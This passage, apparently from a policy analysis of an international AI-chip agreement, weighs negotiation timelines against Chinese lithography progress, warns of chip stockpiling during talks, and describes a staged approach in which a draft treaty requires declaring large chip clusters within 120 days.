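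If the agreement took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an international body would own the existing plants in 2033 or 2034 and open its first new ones around 2036 or 2037. Chinese immersion machines will probably be in large-scale use at 7 nanometres in 2031 to 2035, and Chinese EUV machines in commercial use in 2034 to 2039. The body could therefore take over the existing plants while they still made nearly all the world's AI computing power. An agreement that took as long as START would probably come too late even to do that.

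Chips would also accumulate outside the agreement during the talks. If Huawei made a million H100-equivalents a year from 2028, it would have four million more by the end of 2031, enough for twenty of the example's runs at once with 2026 algorithms. Governments that expected an agreement might stockpile chips faster, as Chinese firms did with Samsung's memory before the December 2024 controls.

A staged approach would limit this. The four researchers would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as political support grew. The draft treaty gives members only 120 days after it takes effect to bring their large chip clusters into declared facilities. Governments could agree to count chips this way years before they settled who should own the fabs.
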